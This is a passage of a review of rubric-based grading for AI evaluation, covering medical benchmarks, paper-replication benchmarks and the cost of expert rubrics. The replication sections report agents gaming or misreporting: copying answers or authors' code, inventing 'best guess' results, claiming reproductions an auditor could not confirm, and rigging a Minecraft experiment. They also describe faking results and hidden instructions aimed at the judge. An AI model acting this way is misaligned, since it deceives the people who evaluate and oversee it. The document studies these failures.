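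In one pair, about a child's ear infection, the original answer suggested paracetamol or ibuprofen and the altered one suggested aspirin, which is nearly the same mistake as in answer C of the fever example. A medical student and a physiotherapist both recognised the danger. They were among 12 reviewers, including five doctors, who looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Each pair had two reviewers, who agreed 69.2% of the time. They disagreed mostly about errors such as invented studies and unjustified certainty, which make advice more persuasive without changing what it recommends.

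On all three benchmarks, the most common result was that the error made no difference to the score.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

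The last column counts a tie as half a success:

$$\text{paired AUROC}=\text{share of pairs with original higher}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{share of ties}$$

A value of 1 means that the original always wins, and 0.5 is what coin tosses would give.

Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how often the inserted errors lowered the score. An error should rarely improve an answer, so when the altered answer scored higher, as it did in 11.2% of pairs, the judge probably marked the same content inconsistently. That inconsistency should favour the original about as often. If so, the errors themselves lowered the score in only about 20% of pairs (31.1 minus 11.2).

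Changing the judge model helps only a little. On a closely matched set of HealthBench pairs, paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of the three judges scored the original answer above the one with inserted errors in most pairs. Changing the model that inserted the errors made almost no difference.

### Which errors leave the score unchanged

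The type of error mattered much more than the judge. The next table combines three results for HealthBench. The second column shows how often the original scored higher. The third shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the changed content, by majority vote of three models. The last column, based on only nine pairs per type, shows the share of clinical reviews in which the reviewer said the error could change diagnosis or treatment.

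| Error | Original scored higher | No criterion about it | Judged consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient to wait who needs care | 72.8% | 24% | 100% |
| Recommends a treatment that evidence contradicts | 60.5% | 45% | 94% |
| Recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 47% | 94% |
| Sends a patient to urgent care needlessly | 46.6% | 47% | 72% |
| Leaves out a critical step | 33.6% | 35% | 94% |
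| Gives the wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 41% | 78% |
| Applies a finding too broadly | 20.3% | 64% | 67% |
| Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 72% | 100% |
| Adds an unsupported diagnosis | 19.0% | 80% | 72% |
| Cites an invented study or guideline | 18.8% | 95% | 50% |
| Claims too much certainty | 17.8% | 79% | 67% |
| Gives the wrong threshold for acting | 15.8% | 88% | 100% |

The thirteenth type, failing to ask for information, had only six pairs.

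The most worrying rows are those for doses and thresholds, such as the potassium level at which a patient needs same-day emergency care. Every reviewer considered errors in these consequential, yet the errors barely affected the scores. A physician writing a rubric can easily foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention urgency, but it is much harder to foresee every number an answer might include, especially when the answer is long and brings up drugs the physician never considered.

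Farrow and colleagues conclude that what rubrics detect is limited mainly by coverage, meaning whether any criterion addresses the altered content. The table mostly supports this, but omissions and wrong diagnoses fit less well. A relevant criterion existed for 65% of omissions, but the original answer scored higher in only 34%. Their loose definition of relevance may partly explain this. A criterion counted as relevant to a dose error if it referred to the drug, so "Recommends amoxicillin" would count, even though an answer with ten times the right dose would still meet it.

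Farrow and colleagues report a paired AUROC of 0.61 for question-specific criteria and 0.54 for shared ones, but the 0.61 covers only the 1,170 of 14,374 specific criteria that the three models labelled as relevant to the error. The other 92% scored 0.508, which is practically chance. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 0.52 for specific criteria as a whole, which is lower than for shared ones. Specific criteria are therefore more useful than shared ones for detecting an error only when they address the right content.

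Shared criteria did about as well as relevant specific criteria when the error was an obviously bad recommendation, scoring 0.667 against 0.677 on treatments that evidence contradicts. They did worse on wrong thresholds (0.501 against 0.638) and wrong doses (0.511 against 0.616). A judge with general medical knowledge can recognise a poor treatment, but it seems to miss wrong numbers unless it is given the correct ones.

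Adding criteria does not solve this. HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but their paired AUROC was no higher, because the extra criteria broke ties in favour of the altered answer almost as often as in favour of the original.

### How much detail does a judge need?

Farrow and colleagues also tested different rubrics on the same errors. They used 490 answer pairs from MedHallu, a dataset that matches correct answers about medical research with false but plausible ones. One rubric was a list of 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy and relevance, which they wrote themselves and used for every question. The OpenRubrics method produced about 8 fairly general criteria per question. The RubricHub method produced about 29 detailed ones, with access to most of the abstract the correct answer came from. The table gives the paired AUROC for three judges.

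| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 general criteria | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

The weakest judge, Qwen3-14B, gained most from detail, which supports the trade-off that Starace and colleagues proposed between a careful rubric and a reliable judge. But more detail was not always better for GPT-4.1. It did nearly as well with the 12 general criteria as with RubricHub, and clearly worse than either with OpenRubrics. The general list included three criteria on factual accuracy, which GPT-4.1 could apply using its own knowledge. A strong judge is less likely to use its knowledge when the criteria cover neither specific facts nor accuracy in general.

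With GPT-4.1, more detailed criteria helped on the falsehoods that were hardest to detect, where RubricHub scored 0.792 and the general list scored 0.641. When Farrow and colleagues removed RubricHub's criteria about specific facts from these cases, its score fell to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

They then gave the same abstracts to a small language model trained to tell whether one text supports or contradicts another. Without a rubric, this model separated true answers from false ones almost as well as RubricHub did. In this experiment, the detailed rubric mostly passed on facts from the source text, which a judge could have read instead. This suggests that good source material is about as useful as a rubric made from it for catching false statements. Physicians did not write any of these rubrics, though, and their judgment about what matters might add more than a model's did.

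### Warning the judge about errors

Since the rubrics didn't cover many errors, Farrow and colleagues tried adding criteria. They turned each of their 13 error types into a general criterion with a weight of −7 and had GPT-4.1 apply all of them to the HealthBench answers. It marked the matching criterion as met for 90.6% of invented studies, 86.4% of needless referrals to urgent care and 61.8% of bad treatments, but for only 30.8% of wrong doses, 16.7% of wrong thresholds and 2.2% of omissions. These were the best possible conditions for such a rubric, because the criteria and the errors came from the same list.

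The success with invented studies was also misleading. When Farrow and colleagues replaced 30 of the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 labelled 29 of the answers fabricated. It also labelled 8 of 10 answers that cited older real studies as fabricated. The judge was apparently rejecting citations it did not recognise, and a model trained with this criterion would probably learn to leave out evidence.

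Looking up the facts worked better on doses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 HealthBench pairs in which the two answers had tied and had GPT-4.1 split the answers into separate claims and check each one with a Google search. It identified the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% of all pairs. For wrong doses, the two figures were 88.9% and 93.8%. However, it also called the original text unsupported in 55.3% of pairs. Nobody had verified o3's original answers, so some of these flags may be correct, but the check flags unaltered text too often to be usable as a penalty yet.

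Planted errors are a harsh test of a rubric because each one changes a small part of an otherwise identical answer, and o3's answers had a median length of 492 tokens (words or parts of words). Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a rubric that misses a single wrong number may still rank a good model above a poor one. The test also doesn't measure how often models make these mistakes unprompted. But it shows that a high score is weak evidence that an answer's doses and thresholds are correct, and patients may act on those details.

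### Requiring a minimum number of criteria

HealthBench gives partial credit from the first point. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, argue that this rewards scattered correct statements in answers that omit essential steps. Their Chinese benchmark has 2,500 cases, each with a reference answer that experts reviewed and a rubric of exactly 30 criteria. The judge sees one criterion at a time and does not see the reference answer. All criteria count equally and none are penalties. If an answer meets *s* of them, its credit is

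$$\frac{\max(0,\;s-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets 9 of the 30 criteria scores 0%, one that meets 10 scores about 5%, one that meets 15 scores 29%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. With plain partial credit, the answer that meets 9 would score 30%.

The threshold is based on physicians' performance. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians mark the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so the researchers set the minimum at 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would get no credit.

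Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% when the threshold was applied. Most of this difference of about 20 points comes from the scoring formula, although Zheng and colleagues interpret it as a gap in the models' coverage of clinical requirements. A model that meets 52.1% of the criteria in every case meets 15.6 out of 30, which the formula converts to 31.6%, even though all its answers are well above the threshold.

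The threshold denies credit to very incomplete answers, but any ten criteria are enough to reach it. An answer can therefore pass with polite wording and general advice while missing the most important warning, and a dangerous extra recommendation does not lower its score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious different errors are, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work. HealthBench's negative weights are better suited to medicine in this respect, at least for the errors its physicians foresaw.

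### Physicians' answers and physicians' rubrics

Physicians' answers met about a third of the rubric criteria on ClinConsensus. They should have met most of them if the rubric and the answers described the same standard. Perhaps the physicians wrote briefly and left out what they considered obvious, or the 30 criteria include much that a busy doctor would not think worth saying. Most of the physicians were residents, and Zheng and colleagues had removed cases that models found easy, so a more senior group might have done better. The researchers also selected their reference answers more carefully than these test answers. Still, a judge comparing new answers with a typical physician's reply would reward different things from one applying the rubric.

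None of these studies directly compared rubrics with reference answers. Such a comparison would give one judge the physicians' rubric and another a physician's reference answer, then have both grade the same altered answers. The reference might help with thresholds, because the judge could see that it and the altered answer gave different numbers for the same decision. It would not help when the error concerned a drug that the reference never mentioned, which is also where rubrics fail. Until someone runs the comparison, the high rate of missed errors is a reason to distrust rubric scores as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify preferring reference answers.

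## Author-approved rubrics for replicating research papers

A physician writing a medical rubric has to decide from experience what a good answer contains, but someone writing a rubric for replicating a published paper can start from the paper's method and results and ask its authors about anything it leaves out. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI did both for PaperBench, which uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

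Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper and revised it after internal reviews. One of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds, and approved it. The team contacted 42 authors before 20 agreed to take part.

### Scoring a tree of requirements

Each rubric is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the paper has been reproduced. Below it are the paper's main contributions, which divide into narrower and narrower requirements. The judge marks only the leaves, the requirements that aren't divided further.

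An agent submits a folder of code with a script that runs everything. The researchers copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there before the judge sees any of it. There are three types of leaf, and the judge sees different files for each:

- A code leaf asks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. The judge sees the code but no outputs.
- An execution leaf asks whether the script actually carried out a step. The judge sees the code and the log of the run.
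- A result leaf asks whether the outputs agree with a finding in the paper, for example that removing one term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every set-up. The judge sees the script, the log and the output files, but not the rest of the source code.

Together, the trees for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves, of which 3,674 are code leaves, 4,076 are execution leaves and only 566, or 7%, are result leaves. The smallest tree has 69 leaves, and the largest, for a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, has 1,963.

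Every requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and this repeats up to the top, so leaf counts do not determine the score. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes image classifiers more accurate. Its rubric has two branches, one for the method (weight 3) and one for the main experiment (weight 2).

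| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight in branch | Share of total score | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (3) | The loss function follows the paper's equation | Code | 2 | 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.40 | Yes |
| Method (3) | The learning rate falls as the paper describes | Code | 1 | 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.20 | No |
| Experiment (2) | The script trained and tested on all three datasets | Execution | 1 | 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.10 | Yes |
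| Experiment (2) | The new method wins on all three datasets | Result | 3 | 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.30 | No |

The method branch scores 2/3 and the experiment branch 1/4, so the replication scores (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/4)/5, or 0.50. Adding the shares of the two leaves that were met gives the same number. The tree is therefore equivalent to a flat rubric in which each leaf's weight is its share of the total and no weight is negative. The tree makes the weights easier to set, because an author only compares a few neighbouring requirements at a time. It also prevents a part of the paper from counting for more just because one of its leaves was split into ten.

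This invented submission gets half marks although the paper's main claim failed to replicate. If the new method performed best on all three datasets despite a wrong loss function, the submission would still earn 0.30 for that result. The rubrics list requirements in an order that reflects their dependencies, but they don't record exactly which leaf depends on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding this in future.

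### Why the authors' code could not be the reference

The authors' code is online for almost all the papers, but its gaps and bugs make it a poor reference answer. It also lacks the single script that PaperBench requires, and Starace and colleagues do not expect it to score 100% on their rubrics. A judge that treated it as the reference would penalise an agent for fixing a bug, or for running an experiment whose code the authors never released.

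Later papers have the same problem. For *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check what authors release. Of the 687 papers the agent verified, 33% came with code, data and trained models, and 13% came without code. For seven of the benchmark's papers, a released settings file or model description contradicts the paper.

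In PaperBench, a rubric replaces a reference implementation, but the judge still has the paper as a reference. The judge's prompt contains the paper's full text and calls it the "ground truth" for a correct replication. Before looking at the submission, the judge must find the relevant passages and describe what a correct solution would look like. Some leaves of the rubric can't be graded without this step, such as the one for whether a language model has been fine-tuned with the settings in "Section B.1", which the judge has to look up.

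Each paper also has an addendum with its authors' clarifications, which fill gaps in the paper, and a note of anything outside the task. Both the agent and the judge receive the addendum. Only the judge receives the rubric and the extra reference notes, so the agent has to work out from the paper what matters. However, the agent can read all of the paper's results, so it can see most of the reference.

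PaperBench's rubrics therefore depend on a detailed description of finished work and on authors who are willing to explain it.

### Comparing model judges with people

To test their judge, Starace and colleagues collected partial replications of five papers, some of them modified versions of the authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers treated these human grades as correct. They measured the judge's agreement with the human grades using F1, which combines precision (the share of leaves the judge marked as met that really were met) and recall (the share of leaves really met that the judge marked as met). The table gives the results for four judge models and for random marking.

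| Judge | All leaves | Code | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it was nearly as good as o1 and much cheaper. It was most reliable when grading results and least reliable when grading code. In the medical tests, by contrast, judges often missed wrong numbers. The difference is probably that a PaperBench judge can look up the right number in the paper, whereas complicated code can't be checked by comparing two numbers.

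The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it marked about one leaf in six wrongly. It seldom gave weak submissions undeserved credit. If it had wrongly passed one in six unmet leaves, a worthless submission would have scored about 17%, but the agent that ran on o3-mini averaged only 2.6% on the benchmark and 5.1% on code leaves alone. The judge was compared with a single set of human marks, which were treated as correct, so the test cannot show how often two human experts would have disagreed.

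The researchers also tried a coarser rubric on one submission. They merged everything below the third level of the tree, so the judge scored whole branches between 0 and 1. The total score was close to the full tree's, and grading cost a tenth as much. PaperBench's rubrics may therefore be more detailed than a good judge needs, but the researchers got unsatisfactory results in other cases and call the experiment preliminary.

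### What the 2025 scores measured

In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. The other four models scored 6.0% or less. Most agents stopped early, claiming they had finished or hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%.

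The researchers also recruited people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each paper, and the table uses the best attempt on each of three papers after 48 hours of work. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%.

| | Overall | Code | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 without the option to stop, 20 papers | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
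| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

o1 earned almost a quarter of the marks without matching any results. Its score mostly shows that it wrote code that looked right to a judge, on the type of leaf where that judge was least reliable. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that correct code would produce the right results when run, but that nobody can fully verify it without running it.

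A cheaper version of the benchmark skips the run and grades only the rubric's code leaves. On that version, o1 scored 43.4%. Its scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.48, which the researchers call weak. Differences in code scores therefore account for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in full scores. The researchers recommend the cheaper version only as a rough first indication.

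By June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5% on PaperBench. That figure may come from the code-only version or a different judge, so it doesn't establish that scores have tripled since 2025. Models have improved, though, and researchers have tested several of the strongest on newer replication benchmarks.

### Copying code and copying answers

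Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes in rubrics of this size, and they leave tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to future work. None of the three types of leaf covers where the code came from, so an agent that downloaded the original authors' code could meet many criteria that assume the work is original. The researchers addressed this with a separate rule banning websites that hold the original authors' code or other replications. They searched the agents' logs for those addresses and gave a score of zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that had used them.

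An agent could also fake results by writing a program that puts the paper's published numbers, which the agent can read, into a new file during the run. The judge might miss this because it does not see most of the source code when it grades a result leaf. Running the script on a fresh machine exposes files that the agent prepared in advance, but not numbers faked during the run. Agents can't have done this much in 2025, since they matched almost no results.

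However, some agents copy numbers when they can. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turned 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks with numerical answers. A program grades the answers without a rubric, checking whether each falls within a tolerance that the original paper's authors set to allow for legitimate differences between methods. The agent normally gets a copy of the paper with the answers masked and is told not to copy results from it.

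Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% when the researchers masked the answers and 46% when they left them visible. The scores of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 7 to 9 points, while three other models did not improve. The researchers ran the test with visible answers only once, so the smaller gains are uncertain. When models copied an answer, they had often tried and failed several times to calculate it.

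Ten of the papers' authors also read the logs of three models working on their papers and rated the logs for cheating, on a scale where 1 means blatant cheating, 3 means minor concerns and 4 means no sign of cheating. The averages were 3.85 for o3, 3.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the work therefore looked clean, though experts occasionally caught agents making up a "best guess" after a calculation failed. Ye and colleagues report seeing no guessing or cheating in their final runs, which used improved prompts and masking.

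A purely numerical reference also misses details that appear in the logs. In one task, o3 had to compare models of increasing complexity. It used the wrong formula and put the peak in the wrong place, but it found the right overall pattern, a steep rise followed by a slow decline. The paper's author wrote that it had captured the "spirit" of the task. This attempt would get no credit under numerical grading, but a rubric could give it credit for the parts that worked. In another task, an agent fitted a simplified model to the light from galaxies and recorded that a second component was absent, although it had never looked for one. An expert recognised the mistake, but Ye and colleagues warn that such errors may not be obvious to others.

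### Checking how an agent got its result

Salunkhe and colleagues use a single score to grade whether an agent reproduces a published number and how it does so. For each of 100 papers, they choose one result in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The result usually comes from the smallest experiment that still supports the paper's main claim. The agent is told the number, so reporting it doesn't show that the agent replicated the result. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the work by tracing every reported number to the run that produced it. If the records leave doubt, it recalculates the result from the saved outputs. The same rubric, scored from 0 to 10, applies to every paper, and an agent that copies the number from the paper scores 0.

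An agent's own report is poor evidence of success. Across 400 attempts, four agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 73, so at least 55 claims failed the audit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

The auditor's verdicts on whether a result had been reproduced agreed with human graders at an F1 of 0.82. PaperBench's similar score of 0.83 measures agreement on thousands of separate rubric leaves, whereas this one measures agreement on a single verdict for each whole attempt. Each attempt had only one human grader, so this test doesn't measure disagreement between people either.

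Grading against a fixed number can also fail an attempt that contains no mistake. In 76 attempts, more than the number of confirmed reproductions, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced these papers on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or chance and hardware caused the difference. Their scale gives such attempts partial marks, but a strict comparison with the reference would count them simply as failures.

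*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) combines a detailed hidden rubric with a reference solution. Its 93 tasks, from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics, have 3,168 criteria in total. For each task, an expert first reproduces the experiment and keeps the raw numbers, simulator logs and records showing that the calculation settled on a stable answer. This material helps set the criteria and tolerances, and the judge can consult it during grading. The agent sees the paper's published values but none of the expert's material.

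The evaluators then delete everything the agent's program has produced and run the program again without internet access. Only files from this second run count as evidence. A reported result needs both the raw output and the analysis that derives the result from it, which makes it much harder to cheat by writing published numbers into a file. Experts also test each rubric on successful, partly successful and invalid replications before using it. These tests include fake submissions with copied outputs or hidden instructions to the judge.

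This design requires an expert to solve the task before grading anyone else's solution, so it lacks one of the supposed advantages of rubrics. However, the expert's solution shows that the task is possible, and the rubric's tolerances are based on a real run instead of a guess.

The results also show that partial credit can mislead. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.08%, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Across all ten agents, average scores were about 62% for setting up the scientific model and for running it, but 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both setup and running, it achieved a full reproduction only 17.4% of the time.

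On a smartphone antenna task, for instance, GPT-6 Astra matched several secondary measurements but missed the central one, and scored 43.5%. It also listed a critical length as a parameter but didn't use it in the model, an error that a judge would have missed if it had only searched the code for that length.

### Using replication rubrics for training

All of these benchmarks test finished models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) instead uses replication scores as a training reward. In its Replica tasks, an agent gets a paper with one figure blacked out and has an hour to reproduce the figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent must design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

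Replica uses Claude Opus 4.7 instead of an expert to fill in the details of each task's rubric. In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could not produce reliable PaperBench rubrics from start to finish, but Replica's rubrics are easier to write because they have only five headings: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithful implementation, good use of computing time, and scientific integrity. Claude does not see the original figure, because the researchers want the rubric to be about the paper's claim and not about the exact numbers or the range of an axis. The judge, GPT-5.5, gets the rubric, the original figure, the agent's code, and a full record of the agent's work.

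The record matters because a poor experiment can produce a convincing figure. In one task, an agent that plays Minecraft is supposed to learn skills and reuse them on new problems. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the agent a ready-made library of skills, including some that solved the test problems. The resulting figure could resemble the original even though the agent had learned nothing.

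Falck and colleagues compared the rubric judge with the same model given one general prompt for every task. They also asked experts to rank the same attempts. The table shows their rank correlations as the share of pairs of attempts that two rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties. Random ordering would give 50%.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
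| Rubric judge and expert | 0.19 | about 60% |
| General judge and expert | 0.15 | about 58% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| General judge, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |

The researchers chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. Even so, the rubric barely improved agreement with experts. Its main benefit was consistency, since averaging three runs of the rubric judge gave as steady a score as averaging eight runs of the general judge. Consistency is valuable in training, where random differences between scores push the model in random directions, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

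With this reward, the researchers trained Faraday, a fairly small model that directs GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and on 60% of unseen tasks from other sciences. But the same judge provided both the training reward and these scores, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge scores highly.

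In a study that partly addresses this, human experts compared 41 of Faraday's attempts with attempts by the other two models, all from cases where the judge had given Faraday a large advantage. The experts preferred Faraday to both models in 29 cases, which is well above chance, so the training did produce some improvements that people recognise. In the other 12, they did not share the judge's clear preference. Because the cases were selected this way, the study cannot show whether experts would prefer Faraday on average.

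## What expert rubrics have cost in hours and money

Replica is one of many projects that have models write rubrics because experts are expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls the cost of expert-written ones prohibitive and says it motivates the automatic methods. But few figures are published. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for robots and similar systems, found that most papers report no comparable budgets or hours. Projects that do report hours often count several kinds of work together. A team pays to write and check a rubric once, and to make any later revisions, but it pays to apply the rubric every time it grades an answer.

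### Twenty clinicians and 919 hours

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They studied Hyperscribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts updates to the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real appointments and 87 synthetic.

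For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes written by different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria, starting from either a blank rubric or one already filled in from the case. The finished rubrics had a median of five criteria and no penalties. They were also meant to include two standard criteria, that the note is complete and that it doesn't repeat what is already in the chart.

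The clinicians who wrote these rubrics therefore had material to work from. A clinician who has just seen a good note and a bad one can write down how they differ, which is easier than imagining what might go wrong. The transcript also contained most of the facts a correct note needed.

A model checked each rubric by using it to score the clinician's best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed and 2,737 (47%) failed. A failure was not necessarily the writer's fault, because some notes were so alike that one clinician described looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference". The test removed rubrics that did not separate the notes well, which partly explains why the accepted rubrics had a median gap of 83% between best and worst notes.

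The clinicians logged 919 hours over five months. Shah and colleagues divide this by 3,108 accepted rubrics (they report 3,060 elsewhere) and get 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The hours also cover reading cases, ranking notes and reviewing scores, so the writing alone took less time. But the study used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, two per case. Dividing the same hours by that number gives 33.5 minutes and about $56 per rubric used.

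OpenAI's o3 model wrote one rubric per case from the same case materials for about $14 in total, or $0.02 each. Shah and colleagues describe this as roughly 1,000 times cheaper, but the model's rubrics, unlike the experts', did not have to pass the best-and-worst test. If a clinician spent five minutes reading each model-written rubric, each would cost about $8.35, and an expert's rubric would cost only three and a half times as much.

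To see whether the cheap rubrics gave similar results, the researchers had seven successive versions of Hyperscribe each produce ten notes per case. A model scored the notes with two clinicians' rubrics and with o3's, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Hyperscribe version | Median score | Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics | Agreement between a clinician's rubric and the model's |
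|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55 means two rubrics put about 78% of pairs of notes in the same order, and 0.42 means about 71%. Clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's on the first four versions, but not on the last three.

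Shah and colleagues give two reasons. As the notes improved, their scores bunched near the maximum, which made them harder to rank and lowered agreement between clinicians. They also say the model's rubrics improved, but this is doubtful because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, which apparently served for all seven versions. It seems more likely that the notes changed, and that the remaining differences concerned things both kinds of rubric covered, such as completeness.

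No clinician ranked the ten notes directly, so the table compares the rubrics as a model applied them. The researchers acknowledge that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasising different clinical matters. The results support using o3's rubrics to compare versions of this software, but they don't show that the rubrics would catch a dangerous omission.

### Hours per task in other projects

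PaperBench's rubrics are among the most time-consuming. Each took many tens of hours over several weeks, including its addendum. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to the standard they wanted. If "many tens" means about 60 hours, each of the average rubric's 416 leaves took about nine minutes. The clinical rubrics took about three and a half minutes per criterion, so most of the difference in total time comes from the number of criteria.

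Other projects fall between these two. In *PPT-EVAL*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) test agents on 120 PowerPoint editing tasks. Models wrote the first drafts of the rubrics, which took about 150 hours of human work, or 75 minutes each. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) estimate 9 to 18 hours of expert work for each of 110 tasks in which an agent searches the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web searches, took at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites over 40 hours per task for FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that relies on the software's maintainers.

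| Project | What the hours cover | Expert hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Rubric and addendum, including reviews | many tens |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers' work on a task | over 40 |
| Gill and colleagues | Task and the program that grades it | 9–18 |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Task and the program that grades it | at least 7.7 |
| PPT-Eval | Correcting and testing a model's draft rubric | 1.25 |
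| Shah and colleagues | Reading a case, ranking notes, writing and checking one rubric | 0.3 per accepted rubric |

Only the rows for PaperBench, PPT-Eval and the clinical study describe rubric work without including the invention of the task. Grading programs also take longer to write than criteria in plain English, because somebody has to debug them. The table therefore shows how widely the hours and money vary, but not which team worked most efficiently.

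### Checking and repairing rubrics

Models have made first drafts of rubrics very cheap, so more of the expense is now in checking them. Six experts reviewed the PPT-Eval drafts and had to fix more than 81% of them. One task required a slide with three columns, the last explaining the difference between two eye conditions. The model's rubric included a check for the three-column layout but none for rearranging the text or writing the explanation, so an expert added both. Other drafts contained broken code or gave no credit for half-finished tasks.

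The experts then exchanged rubrics and tried them on files at different stages of completion. Later, the researchers tested the rubrics for 30 tasks on solutions that people had made for the purpose, and found more problems to fix. Similarly, when Gill and colleagues had Claude Code write the first version of their grading programs, its drafts always contained mistakes or missed steps.

Rubrics that experts write themselves also need checking. For PRBench, the legal and financial benchmark, a second expert reviewed and edited each rubric. In a final check, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which Akyürek and colleagues reasonably present as evidence of quality. But PRBench has between 17 and 18 criteria per rubric, so 6.1% disagreement amounts to about one disputed criterion in each, even after review.

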